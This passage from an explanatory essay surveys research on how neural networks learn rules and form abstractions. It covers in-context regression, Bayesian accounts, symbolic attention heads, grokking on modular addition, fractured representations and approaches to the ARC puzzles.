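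They compared the transformer with least squares, the standard method for such problems. Least squares finds the coefficients with the smallest total squared error on the examples and, if several sets fit equally well, picks the one closest to zero. After only the first example above, it would set the second coefficient to 0 and answer 6. No method has a lower average error on these prompts, and the transformer's error was close to that of least squares for any number of examples. On a scale where always answering 0 gives an error of about 1, least squares reaches zero error after 20 examples. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Averaging the outputs of the most similar examples did far worse, so the transformer was doing more than the copying described above.

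The transformer's error was too low to be explained by memorising functions during training and picking the closest one. The best match among the 32 million sets of coefficients it had seen would have given an error of about 0.2. Another transformer, trained on only 10,000 distinct sets, reached a similarly low error, although its best match would have given about 0.5.

The researchers also tested prompts that differed from the training prompts, such as ones with noise added to the outputs or with the final input drawn from a different region than the examples. The transformer remained reasonably accurate. Scaling the final input to twice or one-sixteenth its usual size barely raised the error, which grew slowly beyond that range. Learning theory's guarantees don't hold when test cases come from a new source, but the learned procedure mostly kept working here, on new prompts that still used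 the same kind of function.

Separate transformers learned other kinds of functions. One trained on decision trees could learn a new tree from 100 examples in its prompt and did better than the standard tree-learning algorithms. Another, trained on functions computed by small neural networks, could also learn the simpler functions above. Each transformer's inductive bias when processing a prompt came from the functions it was trained on.

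### Choosing between rules

*An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) proposes that a model infers the concept shared by the examples in a prompt using the same ability it uses to infer what kind of document it is reading. A model needs that ability to predict long documents well, because they tend to stay on one subject and in one style.

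Suppose a model considers only two rules for a number puzzle, doubling and squaring, and doubling was four times as common in its training text. The priors are then 0.8 for doubling and 0.2 for squaring. Suppose also that, whichever rule applies, the text gives the correct output with probability 0.9 and any particular wrong number with probability 0.01.

The first example is 2 → 4. Both rules give 4, so the probabilities stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If the prompt then ended with the input 5, the model would give the output 10 a probability of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.01, or about 72%, and the output 25 about 19%.

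The second example is 3 → 9. We multiply each rule's probability by the probability it gave to 9:

doubling: 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008
squaring: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

Dividing by the total, 0.188, gives about 4% for doubling and 96% for squaring, so the model has in effect learned that this prompt is about squaring. It now gives 25 a probability of about 86% and 10 about 5%.

Wu and colleagues point out that their definition of induction picks the most probable rule that fits the examples if a rule's complexity is −log of its prior probability. A Bayesian learner instead averages over the rules, and the bound on Solomonoff's mixture also applies to this average. With N equally likely rules, the learner loses at most log₂ N bits more in total than someone who knows the rule from the start. For 1,024 rules this is 10 bits, or 0.1 bits per example over 100 examples. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context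 Learning* (2023) reports an error bound of the same form for one theoretical model of transformers.

To test their explanation, Xie and colleagues built a small artificial dataset whose documents had hidden concepts of this kind. Transformers trained on it showed in-context learning, and so did LSTMs, an older type of network. But the models' accuracy depended on the order of the examples, which wouldn't matter to a Bayesian who treated the examples as independent evidence. Such a learner also can't expect the next example to raise or lower its probabilities on average. In the puzzle above, the probability of doubling is 0.8 after the first example. Its average value after the second example, weighted by how probable the learner thinks each possible output is, must also be 0.8. *AutoElicit* (2024) describes evidence from the same year that language models violate this requirement, so the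 Bayesian account is at best an approximation for them.

The account also implies a limit. If a Bayesian learner gives cubing a prior probability of zero, no number of examples will lead it to infer cubing. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós and colleagues, 2023) examines whether transformers have this limit. It uses a regression task like that of Garg's group, but draws each transformer's training functions from a fixed collection, whose size varies between transformers. It compares each transformer with an exact Bayesian calculation that allows only the functions in that collection.

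When trained on up to about 64 functions, the transformer closely matched this calculation and couldn't solve new functions, but it could solve them when trained on a much larger collection. For a small transformer, the change came at roughly 2,900 functions, and above that number it learned much as if it had an unlimited supply. Each case used the same total number of training prompts, so the improvement came from their variety.

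Raventós and colleagues call the successful transformers non-Bayesian because they departed from the best possible calculation for the functions they were trained on. We could also describe them as roughly Bayesian with a broader prior that includes functions they never saw. Either way, training on a finite set of functions was enough for them to learn functions outside that set.

### An abstract rule about made-up words

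Numbers have an order and sizes, which help a learner to fit a function. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked at rules that depend only on which words are the same. One of their prompts was:

iac ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi ^ ptest
ks ^ ixe ^

The pattern is ABA, so the next word is "ks". Other prompts followed the pattern ABB, in which the third word repeats the second. The researchers picked the word pieces at random, so the model couldn't rely on associations between them. It also couldn't copy whatever had followed "ks" or "ixe" before, since neither appears in the earlier examples. Even so, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B got 95% of such prompts right after two examples.

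By examining the attention heads, Yang and colleagues identified three stages:

1. In early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the words within each example. At the second "iac", the query matches the key of the first "iac". The value that the head brings back mainly represents where in the example the matching word was, rather than which word it was. The vector for the second "iac" now records "same as the first word", which we can call A. The second "ptest" also gets an A. In an ABB example, the third word would match the second and get a B.
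2. In middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* act at the end of the prompt. They attend to the last word of each finished example, where they find A and A, and predict that A comes next.
3. In late layers, *retrieval heads* find the word that has the role A in the unfinished example. This is "ks", which they copy to the output.

To test whether the heads in the first two stages really carry roles, the researchers used pairs of prompts like these:

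| | First example | Second example | Unfinished example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA prompt | iac ilege iac | ptest yi ptest | ks ixe | ks |
| ABB prompt | ilege iac iac | yi ptest ptest | ixe ks | ks |

The finished examples end in the same words in both prompts, and the correct answer to both is "ks". The researchers ran the model on the ABB prompt, saved the outputs of certain heads, and inserted them while the model processed the ABA prompt. If those outputs carried only words, the answer should stay "ks". If they carried roles, the model should now treat the ABA prompt as ABB and favour "ixe". The insertions did push the model towards "ixe". Transferring the ABB prompt's answer can't explain this shift, because that answer was also "ks".

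The effect appeared in early layers at the ends of the finished examples and in middle layers at the end of the prompt, as the three-stage account predicts. A similar test, which swapped the last two words but kept the rule the same, identified the retrieval heads in later layers.

Removing heads gave further evidence. As the researchers removed the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. When they instead removed unimportant heads from the same layers, the probability reached zero only after they had removed almost all of the model's roughly 5,000 heads.

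The roles aren't perfectly abstract, because the outputs of the symbol abstraction heads and symbolic induction heads also contain some information about the particular words. But a simple classifier trained to tell ABA from ABB using these outputs was over 98% accurate on new words, so part of each output represents the rule independently of the words. People's reasoning also depends on content. Wason's card puzzle, for example, became easier for them when it was about beer drinkers. Yang and colleagues suggest that people may use approximate symbols too.

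The symbolic induction heads were mostly different from ordinary induction heads, and scores for the two types had a correlation of only 0.11. They overlapped much more with heads that produce *function vectors*, which represent the task a prompt demonstrates. To find such heads, researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt's examples so that it no longer shows the task, then insert a head's output from intact prompts and measure how much this restores the correct answer. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.86 with scores for symbolic induction. So function vectors seem to result from induction over roles, at least for these tasks.

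The researchers ran the same tests on 12 more models. Versions of GPT-2, from 2019, did badly on the task and had no clear symbol abstraction heads. The newer Gemma-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models were nearly perfect after ten examples and had all three types of head. The three stages also appeared in letter-string puzzles like those of Hofstadter and Mitchell, and in analogies based on synonyms and antonyms. But the models used partly different heads for the word analogies, so they don't seem to have one set of heads that handles every abstract rule.

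### Where the symbolic heads come from

Critics such as Gary Marcus have long argued that networks can't reason abstractly without built-in machinery for symbols. Nobody designed the heads that Yang's group found, but a transformer's design might still favour them. Li and Webb (2026) tested this in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* by training small networks from scratch on the ABA and ABB patterns.

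Their transformers developed symbol abstraction heads but not the other two types. The transformers applied the rule with a different operation, which moved the correct word into the part of the vector that determines the output. A model can therefore solve the task without the three stages seen in larger models. *Emergence of symbolic abstraction heads for in-context learning in large language models* (2025) found that even a model with two layers can learn an abstract template.

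Li and Webb measured abstraction by replacing a model's internal signal for one rule with its signal for the other and counting how often the answer changed to match. They called this the flip rate, and usually measured it when a model first reached 95% accuracy. The flip rate was 0% with a vocabulary of 50 tokens, 5% with 100, and close to 100% with 500 or more. When they trained on ten rules instead of two, with the vocabulary still at 100 tokens, the flip rate rose from 5% to 95%.

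Other models trained on data in which half the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B. These models could take a shortcut by finding the answer from a token's identity without using the rule. They did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kind, but their flip rate was near zero. When the tokens' roles were reversed in the test, models with a vocabulary of 100 failed, but models with a large vocabulary succeeded, even though the shortcut was available to them too.

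Removing features of the transformer that seemed useful for handling symbols made little difference. A plain network without attention also reached a flip rate of 100%, though it needed about twice as many training steps as the transformer. For this simple task, varied data mattered much more than the network's design. Li and Webb don't know whether the same is true of large models trained on ordinary text, or how a network without attention represents the rule.

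### Is it only retrieval?

A sceptic could reply that none of this is learning, because a language model has been trained on so many tasks that the examples in a prompt merely indicate which one to perform. Garg and colleagues cited this possibility as a reason for training on functions they could control.

For the models tested, these experiments refute the objection that models look up particular functions or answers. The regression transformer was far more accurate than the best of its 32 million training functions. The transformers that Raventós's group trained on varied tasks solved functions that were not in their training collection. Llama-3.1 completed patterns made of random word pieces. Inserting a role from one prompt into another moved it towards an answer that was wrong for both prompts.

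The objection is stronger if it means that models look up *kinds* of rule. The regression transformer had trained on linear functions millions of times, and the "new" functions in both regression experiments were linear too. Patterns in which one word repeats another are presumably common in the text that Llama-3.1 trained on. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* reports a study in which transformers generalised to classes of function they hadn't seen in training, which is some evidence against even this version. But most of the results here are compatible with a model that learns a set of rule types in training and uses the prompt to pick a type and fill in the details.

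This would still be induction, since every learner chooses from some hypothesis class, as people did in Tenenbaum's number game. A critic could accept this and still argue that people invent new kinds of rules, while models only select and adjust the ones they already have. A large model's success on a puzzle can't settle that disagreement, because nobody has a full list of the kinds of rules in its training text.

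The mechanisms traced here also cover only how a model produces a single token. None of the models in which Yang's group found symbolic heads was a reasoning model. A reasoning model could build up a rule by writing out intermediate steps, even if each step used only familiar operations.

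## How abstractions form in a network's weights

If a language model uses its prompt to choose among kinds of rule it already has, those kinds must have formed in its weights during training. Researchers have followed this process from start to finish in a few networks small enough to analyze in detail. The one they understand best learned to add numbers arranged in a circle, like the hours on a clock.

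### Adding on a circle

Four hours after 10 o'clock is 2 o'clock, which is an example of addition modulo 12. Addition modulo 113 works the same way on a clock with 113 hours, numbered from 0 to 112.

In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small transformers to fill in tables for operations of this kind on 97 numbers. Each number was an arbitrary symbol to the network, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 comes after 4. In one run, on division, the network trained on half of the table and got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed little sign of learning until about 100,000 steps and took nearly a million to become almost perfect. The researchers named this late generalisation "grokking". But with x³ + xy² + y, the networks only memorised their training examples, even when these made up 95% of the table.

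*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) reverse-engineers a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. The transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the rest rose to nearly 100%.

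The network had learned to turn numbers into angles. On the ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300° and 4 becomes 120°. The network represents an angle by its cosine and sine:

cos 300° = 0.5, sin 300° = −0.87
cos 120° = −0.5, sin 120° = 0.87

Two identities from school trigonometry then give the cosine and sine of the sum:

cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b = −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5
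sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b = 0.43 + 0.43 = 0.87 (rounded)

These belong to 60°, which is 2 o'clock. To find the answer, the network gives every candidate c a score,

cos(a + b − c) = cos(a + b) · cos c + sin(a + b) · sin c.

The score is 1 for 2 o'clock, 0.87 for 3 o'clock and −1 for 8 o'clock, and the highest score wins.

On a single clock with 113 hours, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which is almost a tie. The network separates them by using several clocks that run at different speeds. In the main network that Nanda's group studied, adding 1 moved the hands of five clocks by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 steps out of 113. On the first clock, an answer that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998, because 8 × 14 = 112 is almost a full turn. On the second it scores −0.99. If the five clocks count equally, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one about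 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues altered the network to test whether it relied on the wave patterns in its weights or whether they were a by-product. Removing any one of the five speeds from the network's output made its predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five speeds reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output had been making its predictions worse. In the layer that feeds the output, they kept only ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each speed, and the loss halved. When they deleted only those ten, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

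Once they knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes it built the clocks, although its loss on unseen pairs hardly moved. Its performance on unseen pairs suddenly improved only between 9,400 and 14,000 passes, when it shed the memorised answers. So the general rule had formed well before the sudden improvement that seemed to mark its discovery.

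Networks seem to switch from memorising to the clocks largely because of weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The clocks solve the task with smaller weights than memorising does, so weight decay favours them, much as Wilson's penalty on higher powers favoured squaring. Nanda's networks never grokked without weight decay or some similar pressure. However, Power and colleagues trained a network on division without weight decay and it still generalised, though extremely late, so other features of training can have the same effect.

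This network formed an abstraction by the definition used here. The pairs (3, 4) and (5, 2) end up at the same point on each clock, and a formula that depends only on the sum and the candidate answer accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. We can also test all 12,769 pairs, so this is a rare case in which we can check whether a system holds a rule. But the network can apply the rule only to those 113 symbols.

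Other networks have learned the clocks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports the same identities in an image generator that learned modular addition from pictures. But *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn the task by a different algorithm, so a network's design affects which abstraction it forms.

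### Looking for concepts in large models

Researchers don't know in advance which abstractions to look for in a large language model. They search for *features*, which are directions in the model's internal vectors, each corresponding to a concept. A feature for smallness, for example, should be active whether the text contains "small", "tiny" or the French "petit", and inactive when the text is about something else.

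Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the model's vectors by adding together a few directions from a large dictionary. Because it can use only a few at a time, it rebuilds the vectors best when the directions are useful in many contexts. Researchers then read the passages in which a direction is most active and guess what it stands for.

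That guess may be wrong, and even if it is right, the model may not use the feature. To find out, researchers change the feature while the model is running. Suppose a model is asked in English and in French for the opposite of "small", and researchers replace its internal feature for "small" with the one for "hot". If the answers change to "cold" and "froid", both languages depend on a shared representation. If only the English answer changes, the model handles the two languages separately. Yang's group used the same kind of test to show that some attention heads carry roles.

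Dictionaries of features are still very incomplete. One way to measure this is to run the model on vectors rebuilt from the dictionary instead of the originals. In the forum post *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq puts the best result he knows of at about 0.1 of the original model's performance, for a dictionary of 16 million directions that OpenAI made for GPT-4. He guesses that most dictionaries do worse, though he found it hard to convert many published results to his measure. He adds that a good score wouldn't prove that the features are real, since the model's own neurons rebuild its vectors perfectly. A feature that passes an intervention test is good evidence that a model has an abstraction, but because dictionaries are so incomplete, failing to find one is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

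### A rule that no single document contained

Another way to study abstractions in the weights is to scatter evidence for a new fact across many training documents, then ask the model about the fact. Treutlein and colleagues (2024) did this in *Connecting the Dots* with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on short documents such as "The distance between City 50337 and Sydney is 16,900 km". No document identified City 50337 or gave its distance to any city closer than 2,000 km. They then asked the models what City 50337 was, without giving any distances in the prompt or letting the models write out their reasoning.

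The made-up name stood for Paris. Across five hidden cities, GPT-3.5 named the right one 56% of the time. When asked to pick a food eaten in the city from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, it gave the right one an average probability of 57%. The training had covered only distances and directions, so the model had linked the made-up name to what it already knew about the city.

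Treutlein and colleagues tried four other tasks:

- *Functions.* The models saw single inputs and outputs of 19 functions with meaningless names. They could then write correct code for most of the simple functions, such as x + 14, but struggled with more complicated ones. They could also run functions backwards. They were only slightly better than the baseline at applying one function to the result of another.
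- *Mixtures of functions.* Each document used one of two hidden functions, without naming it. The models learned to predict the outputs almost perfectly but usually couldn't pick out the two functions from a list, though they did better than chance.
- *Coins.* The models saw individual tosses of biased coins. Their stated probabilities were often wrong, but models trained on a coin that landed heads 80% of the time gave "0.8" more probability than models trained on a 70% coin did. This difference was enough to sort 22 of 24 fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models correctly.
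- *Hidden bits.* Each document showed whether the sum of a few hidden 0s and 1s was odd or even. GPT-3.5 gave the right value of each bit a probability of 80% on average.

GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks that both models attempted, and Llama 3 gave similar results on the hidden bits.

The functions task is especially informative because the models could have done well in training without learning any rule. Inputs ran from −99 to 98, and the models saw each input of each function about 13 times, which is often enough to memorise a table of inputs and outputs, but such a table would not have let them write "x + 14". The mixtures task shows the same gap that Liu, Wan and Liu found between predicting and stating a rule, but the functions task shows that a model trained only to predict can sometimes also state the rule.

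Giving GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the documents in its prompt worked worse than fine-tuning on every task, and essentially failed on the tasks involving cities, coins and bits. This doesn't show that learning in the weights is better in general, because the researchers picked tasks to demonstrate it and didn't let the model reason in writing about the examples in its prompt. They describe the ability as unreliable and sensitive to wording, and think the models they tested were unlikely to show it on more complex problems.

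The models already had the concepts of Paris and "add 14", and fine-tuning taught them a new name for each. Players of Tenenbaum's number game similarly recognise powers of two, a concept they already know. The clock network, however, started from random weights, so it had no existing concept of a circle.

### An old theory of abstraction

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether experience alone could produce abstract ideas. Empiricists such as John Locke thought it could. But a general idea of a triangle has to cover triangles with equal and unequal sides, and George Berkeley objected that nobody can picture a triangle that has neither. Rationalists, who think some ideas are innate, complained that empiricists relied on a faculty of abstraction without explaining how it worked.

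In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Cameron Buckner argues that deep convolutional networks, which classify images, supply the missing explanation. Suppose such a network has a detector for vertical edges and applies it at four neighbouring positions in an image. If there is an edge at the third position, the results are 0, 0, 1, 0. If the edge moves to the first, they are 1, 0, 0, 0. The next step keeps only the largest result, which is 1 in both cases, so the network has kept the edge and dropped its exact position. Later layers do the same with combinations of edges, then with parts of objects, until very different pictures of a chair produce similar vectors. Buckner calls this "transformational abstraction". It answers Berkeley, because the network can classify chairs through a series of steps that remove the differences between them, without a picture of a chair in general.

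According to the University of Houston (2018), where he then taught, Buckner concluded that these networks suggest human knowledge comes from experience. That conclusion goes well beyond the evidence, because a network that learns a category from examples shows only that such learning is possible, and people might still learn categories another way. The network isn't a blank slate either, because its designers built in the repeated detectors and the step that discards position. Buckner's later book allows for this. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (2025), a commentary on the book, describes the book's position as a "Domain General Modular Architecture", which permits built-in parts as long as they aren't specific to one subject.

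An older objection is that abstraction by comparison is circular, since someone who compares triangles to find what they share must already have separated triangles from everything else. The people who labelled an image classifier's training pictures did that sorting for it. The clock network also learned from correct answers. A language model needs no such labels, but people who already had the concepts wrote its training text.

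Even so, Buckner's account makes it hard to argue that fitting data and forming abstractions are opposites. A critic can still ask whether the abstractions networks form are good.

### The same skull from two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares pairs of networks that produce the same picture in different ways. Each network takes the coordinates of a pixel and returns its colour, so running it on every pixel draws one image. We can also draw any neuron's output as an image to see how the network builds the picture.

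The first network in each pair came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A visitor saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and got a new generation made by random changes to the parents' networks. Visitors didn't need a goal. One line of descent led to a skull. The researchers then trained a second network, with the same layout of neurons but random starting weights, to copy the skull using gradient descent, the usual training procedure. The skull it produces looks identical to the first.

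The evolved network has left-right symmetry from an early layer onwards, and separate neurons correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network has irregular internal patterns, with no symmetry until the output. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink, whereas changing any weight in the trained network only distorts the picture. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast for a butterfly, where the network trained to copy it has asymmetric internal patterns that don't follow the shape of the wings.

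Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it handles one regularity, such as symmetry, in several unconnected pieces, and entangled because things that should vary separately affect one another. They call the opposite a "unified factored representation". They hypothesise that conventional training tends to produce the fractured kind, and that large models may have it too, which would make it harder for these models to generalise, create and keep learning. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) restates the idea in causal terms, as the claim that two networks can agree on everything we observe and still respond differently when someone intervenes on them.

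If this is right, the theory of simple rules is also less reassuring. Kumar and colleagues point out that the shortest description of one skull needn't include a separate control for the mouth, because the mouth never moves in the data.

They suspect that the order of learning is responsible. In the series of images that led to the skull, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before anything looked like a skull, and later images inherited it. Gradient descent, by contrast, trained the network on the skull image from the start. An earlier experiment supports the view that the fixed target matters more than gradient descent itself. When researchers used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce a given image, without people choosing which images to develop, the resulting networks had many more neurons and connections than the originals.

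### How far the skull reaches

The direct evidence comes from a few small networks that each draw one picture. Training on one skull does little to make a network treat the two halves as instances of a single rule, and Li and Webb found that their networks became abstract only when the training data were varied enough. Kumar and colleagues suggest that training on many skulls might unify the representation, but they leave this for future work.

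The clock network shows that gradient descent does not always produce fractured representations. All five of its clocks contribute to every sum, even though they may look redundant, whereas a fractured network would use different methods for different sums. Kumar and colleagues accept that grokking might repair fractures, but note that grokking depends on the right settings and may be rare when a model learns many things at once.

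Some of the evidence about large models comes from studies of their internal mechanisms. A transformer trained on moves in the board game Othello learned to represent the state of the board, but it updated that representation with many narrow rules, each for a particular group of squares. When Anthropic's Claude added 36 and 59, part of the calculation was that "around 40" plus "around 50" is "around 92". The answer is 95, so another part of the model had to supply the exact digits.

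Kumar and colleagues also cite models' wrong answers. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in three out of three trials, but got the same sum wrong all three times when the objects were chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but not every other word in a sentence. These examples are weaker evidence, because three trials are very few and replacing words is a different task from replacing numbers, since the new words may not fit the grammar. GPT-4 also no longer made the mistake about animals. Kumar and colleagues reply that better answers may hide the same disorder, as in the network trained to draw the skull. That is a fair point, but if correct behaviour can't count against the hypothesis, failures alone shouldn't count for much in its favour, so researchers have to look inside the model to test it.

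Later work on the small networks has made the contrast less stark. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the sparse wiring of an evolved network, gave it new random weights and trained it by gradient descent. The patterns inside were partly organised, often with left-right symmetry, but training never recovered the evolved solution. They got a similar improvement from a densely wired network by repeatedly deleting neurons that nearly duplicated others, which cut it from 5,477 weights to 343. Deleting the same number of weights by standard methods didn't help, and networks with too many or too few layers did worse. Their score was the share of weights that could change while an AI judge still recognised the object. This measure is rough, because a weight that hardly affects the picture counts as much as one that makes a meaningful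 change, such as opening a mouth.

*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reran Picbreeder with AI models choosing the images instead of people. One of the resulting networks drew a skull. No weight in it controlled just the mouth or the eyes, but changing the weights altered the skull smoothly and usually left it looking like a skull. So a search without human taste avoided the worst of the disorder, at least in this one network.

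Two of the hypothesis's originators have since tested whether the organisation of a network affects what it forgets. Further training on new data often damages what a network learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, illustrate their idea with the function y = |x|. A network can represent it as

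y = k · (max(0, x) + max(0, −x)),

where the single weight k sets the slope on both sides. If we train only on positive x until the slope is 1.1, and adjust only k, the negative side becomes steeper too. If we then train back to a slope of 1, both sides return. In an ordinary trained network, the same weights affect both sides in unrelated ways, so each round of training on positive x damages the negative side a little more.

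Lehman and Stanley ran such cycles on hand-built and evolved networks and on conventionally trained ones that gave the same outputs. The hand-built and evolved networks forgot much less. This advantage depends on the new data fitting the network's organisation, and even a moderate change of slope can be too large a step and break the symmetry. The test also detects entanglement better than fracture, because a network with one weight for the positive side and a separate one for the negative side would forget nothing in these cycles even though it had never represented the symmetry.

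## The ARC puzzles as a test of rule induction

The clock network needed nearly 4,000 worked sums, and thousands of passes through them, to find its rule. François Chollet thinks any judgement of intelligence should take into account how much training a system needed. Developers can make a program very good at chess by supplying enough games or by writing enough of the strategy themselves, so its skill is little evidence of how it would handle a task nobody had prepared it for. Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. ARC Prize, the foundation he later started with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, describes it more simply as how quickly a system can learn new skills.

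Leaving out several weightings, his formula averages the following over many tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

A program that plays well after a hundred games scores higher than one that needs a hundred million, and a program gets less credit for strategies its programmers built in. Chollet defined the formula's terms using the lengths of shortest programs, which no computer can calculate in general, so the formula is more useful for designing tests than for exact measurement.

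His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, is an attempt to keep the bottom line of the formula small and roughly equal for everyone. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver's only direct experience of that rule is a few examples. Chollet also tried to write puzzles that need only "core knowledge", which psychologists think people have from infancy or acquire very early. He listed four kinds:

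- objects, which hold together, persist, and affect one another by contact
- agents, which pursue goals
- numbers, including counting, comparing and adding small quantities
- basic geometry, such as lines, symmetry, rotation, and what is inside or touching what

The conditions still aren't quite equal for people and language models. A person sees the shapes in a grid at a glance, while a language model usually receives the grid as rows of digits and has to work out which cells touch.

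### From examples to answer

Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes the format. A puzzle typically has two to six pairs of grids, each at most 30 by 30 cells, in up to ten colours. The solver has to work out the rule and produce the output for a new input. Here is a small made-up puzzle of this kind, in which each digit stands for a colour and 0 is the background:

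    Example 1                Example 2                New input

    3 3 0 0     0 0 0 0      5 0 0 0     0 0 0 0      0 4 0 0
    3 0 0 0  →  0 0 0 0      5 0 2 2  →  0 0 0 0      0 4 0 6
    0 0 0 7     3 3 0 0      0 0 2 2     0 0 2 2      0 4 0 6
    0 0 0 7     3 0 0 0      0 0 0 0     0 0 2 2      0 0 0 0

In the first example, the shape made of 3s survives and moves down two rows. We could explain this by its colour, or by its being on the left, or the highest, or the largest. The second example rules out most of these, because the surviving shape has a different colour, is on the right, and starts lower than the other. It also moves down only one row, which is as far as it can go. "Keep the largest shape and let it fall" fits both examples, and for the new input it gives:

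    0 0 0 0
    0 4 0 0
    0 4 0 0
    0 4 0 0

"Remove straight lines and let everything else fall" also fits both examples, but it would leave the new grid empty. Most people would reject that rule without much thought, which shows the same kind of inductive bias as preferring squaring. The score depends only on the final grid, so a correct answer doesn't guarantee that the solver found the rule the designer intended.

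### Two kinds of abstraction

In his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, Chollet distinguishes abstraction over values from abstraction over programs. Abstraction over values groups things by how close they are to one another, as Buckner's image classifiers do with pictures of chairs. Abstraction over programs groups procedures that have the same steps, even if they act on different things. For example, picking the largest shape and letting it fall has the same structure as picking the heaviest parcel in a van and lowering it to the ground.

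Chollet thought deep learning could do only the first kind. Gradient descent makes small adjustments that each improve the result slightly, but a small change to a program can ruin it. Replacing "largest" with "smallest" in the rule above makes every answer wrong. He concluded that abstraction over programs requires a search through combinations of separate steps.

The clock network is a problem for this view, because it learned an exact algorithm through gradient descent. But it learned from thousands of examples of a single rule, while an ARC solver gets only a handful for each puzzle. So the ARC puzzles test a more specific claim, that networks can't put together a new procedure from very little evidence.

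### What raised the scores

The most direct method is to write a set of simple grid operations by hand and have a computer try combinations of them until one reproduces all the examples. A program of this type won the first ARC contest in 2020, solving about 20% of the puzzles. But 100 operations give a million sequences of three steps and ten billion sequences of five, so the search runs out of time on rules that need many steps.

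A language model can narrow the search by suggesting likely programs. In 2024 Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write around 8,000 Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that worked on the examples. This method solved about half of a public set. Chollet had recommended a similar approach, in which a network guesses plausible steps and a search checks them.

Other solvers produce the output grid directly, without writing a program. Researchers call this transduction, and it resembles Vapnik's suggestion of learning without a general rule. Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues compared the two methods in 2024, using the same kind of network and the same training puzzles. Writing programs worked better for counting, exact calculation and rules that combine several concepts, while transduction worked better for rules that depend on loose visual impressions. The methods solved partly different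 puzzles, so combining them beat either one alone. Programs also have the advantage that a solver can test them on the examples before submitting an answer, which it can't do with an output grid.

The best contest entries of 2024 and 2025 relied on adapting to each puzzle during the test, according to ARC Prize (2025). In test-time training, the solver makes extra examples out of the given ones. For example, three pairs in eight orientations (four rotations, each with its mirror image) make 24, and swapping the colours in ten ways makes 240. The solver trains its network briefly on these before answering, so the network learns the puzzle in its weights as well as from its prompt. The winning entry of 2024 used this method and scored about 54%.

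Some very small networks also do surprisingly well. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model (2025) has about 7 million parameters, far fewer than a language model. It starts with a rough answer and working notes, both stored as vectors. The network updates the notes several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats the cycle with the same weights. This gives it many steps of computation without many parameters, and it solved about 45% of the original ARC puzzles. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, got nearly the same score from a small transformer without such a loop. He trained it from scratch on all the available examples, including those from the test puzzles but not the test puzzles' answers, and gave each puzzle its own learned label so that the network could share what it learned across puzzles. The 75-million-parameter transformer in Cognizant's report solved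 about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles after about four hours on one graphics processor.

These networks had first been trained on other ARC puzzles, and Vakde notes that every concept in the evaluation set also appears in the training set. They may therefore have already learned the kinds of rule that ARC uses and only had to recognise and combine them. *CompressARC*, which won third place among the 2025 papers, is harder to explain this way because it trains a new network on each puzzle alone. The network looks for the shortest description of the examples, and ARC Prize (2025) reports that this method solved 20–34% of puzzles without any other data. Some of the knowledge still came from its designers, who chose a network structure suited to such grids.

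Reasoning models then overtook the specialised entries. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of o3 scored 76% on 100 non-public puzzles, and 88% with about 172 times as much computation. GPT-4o had scored about 5% when it answered directly.

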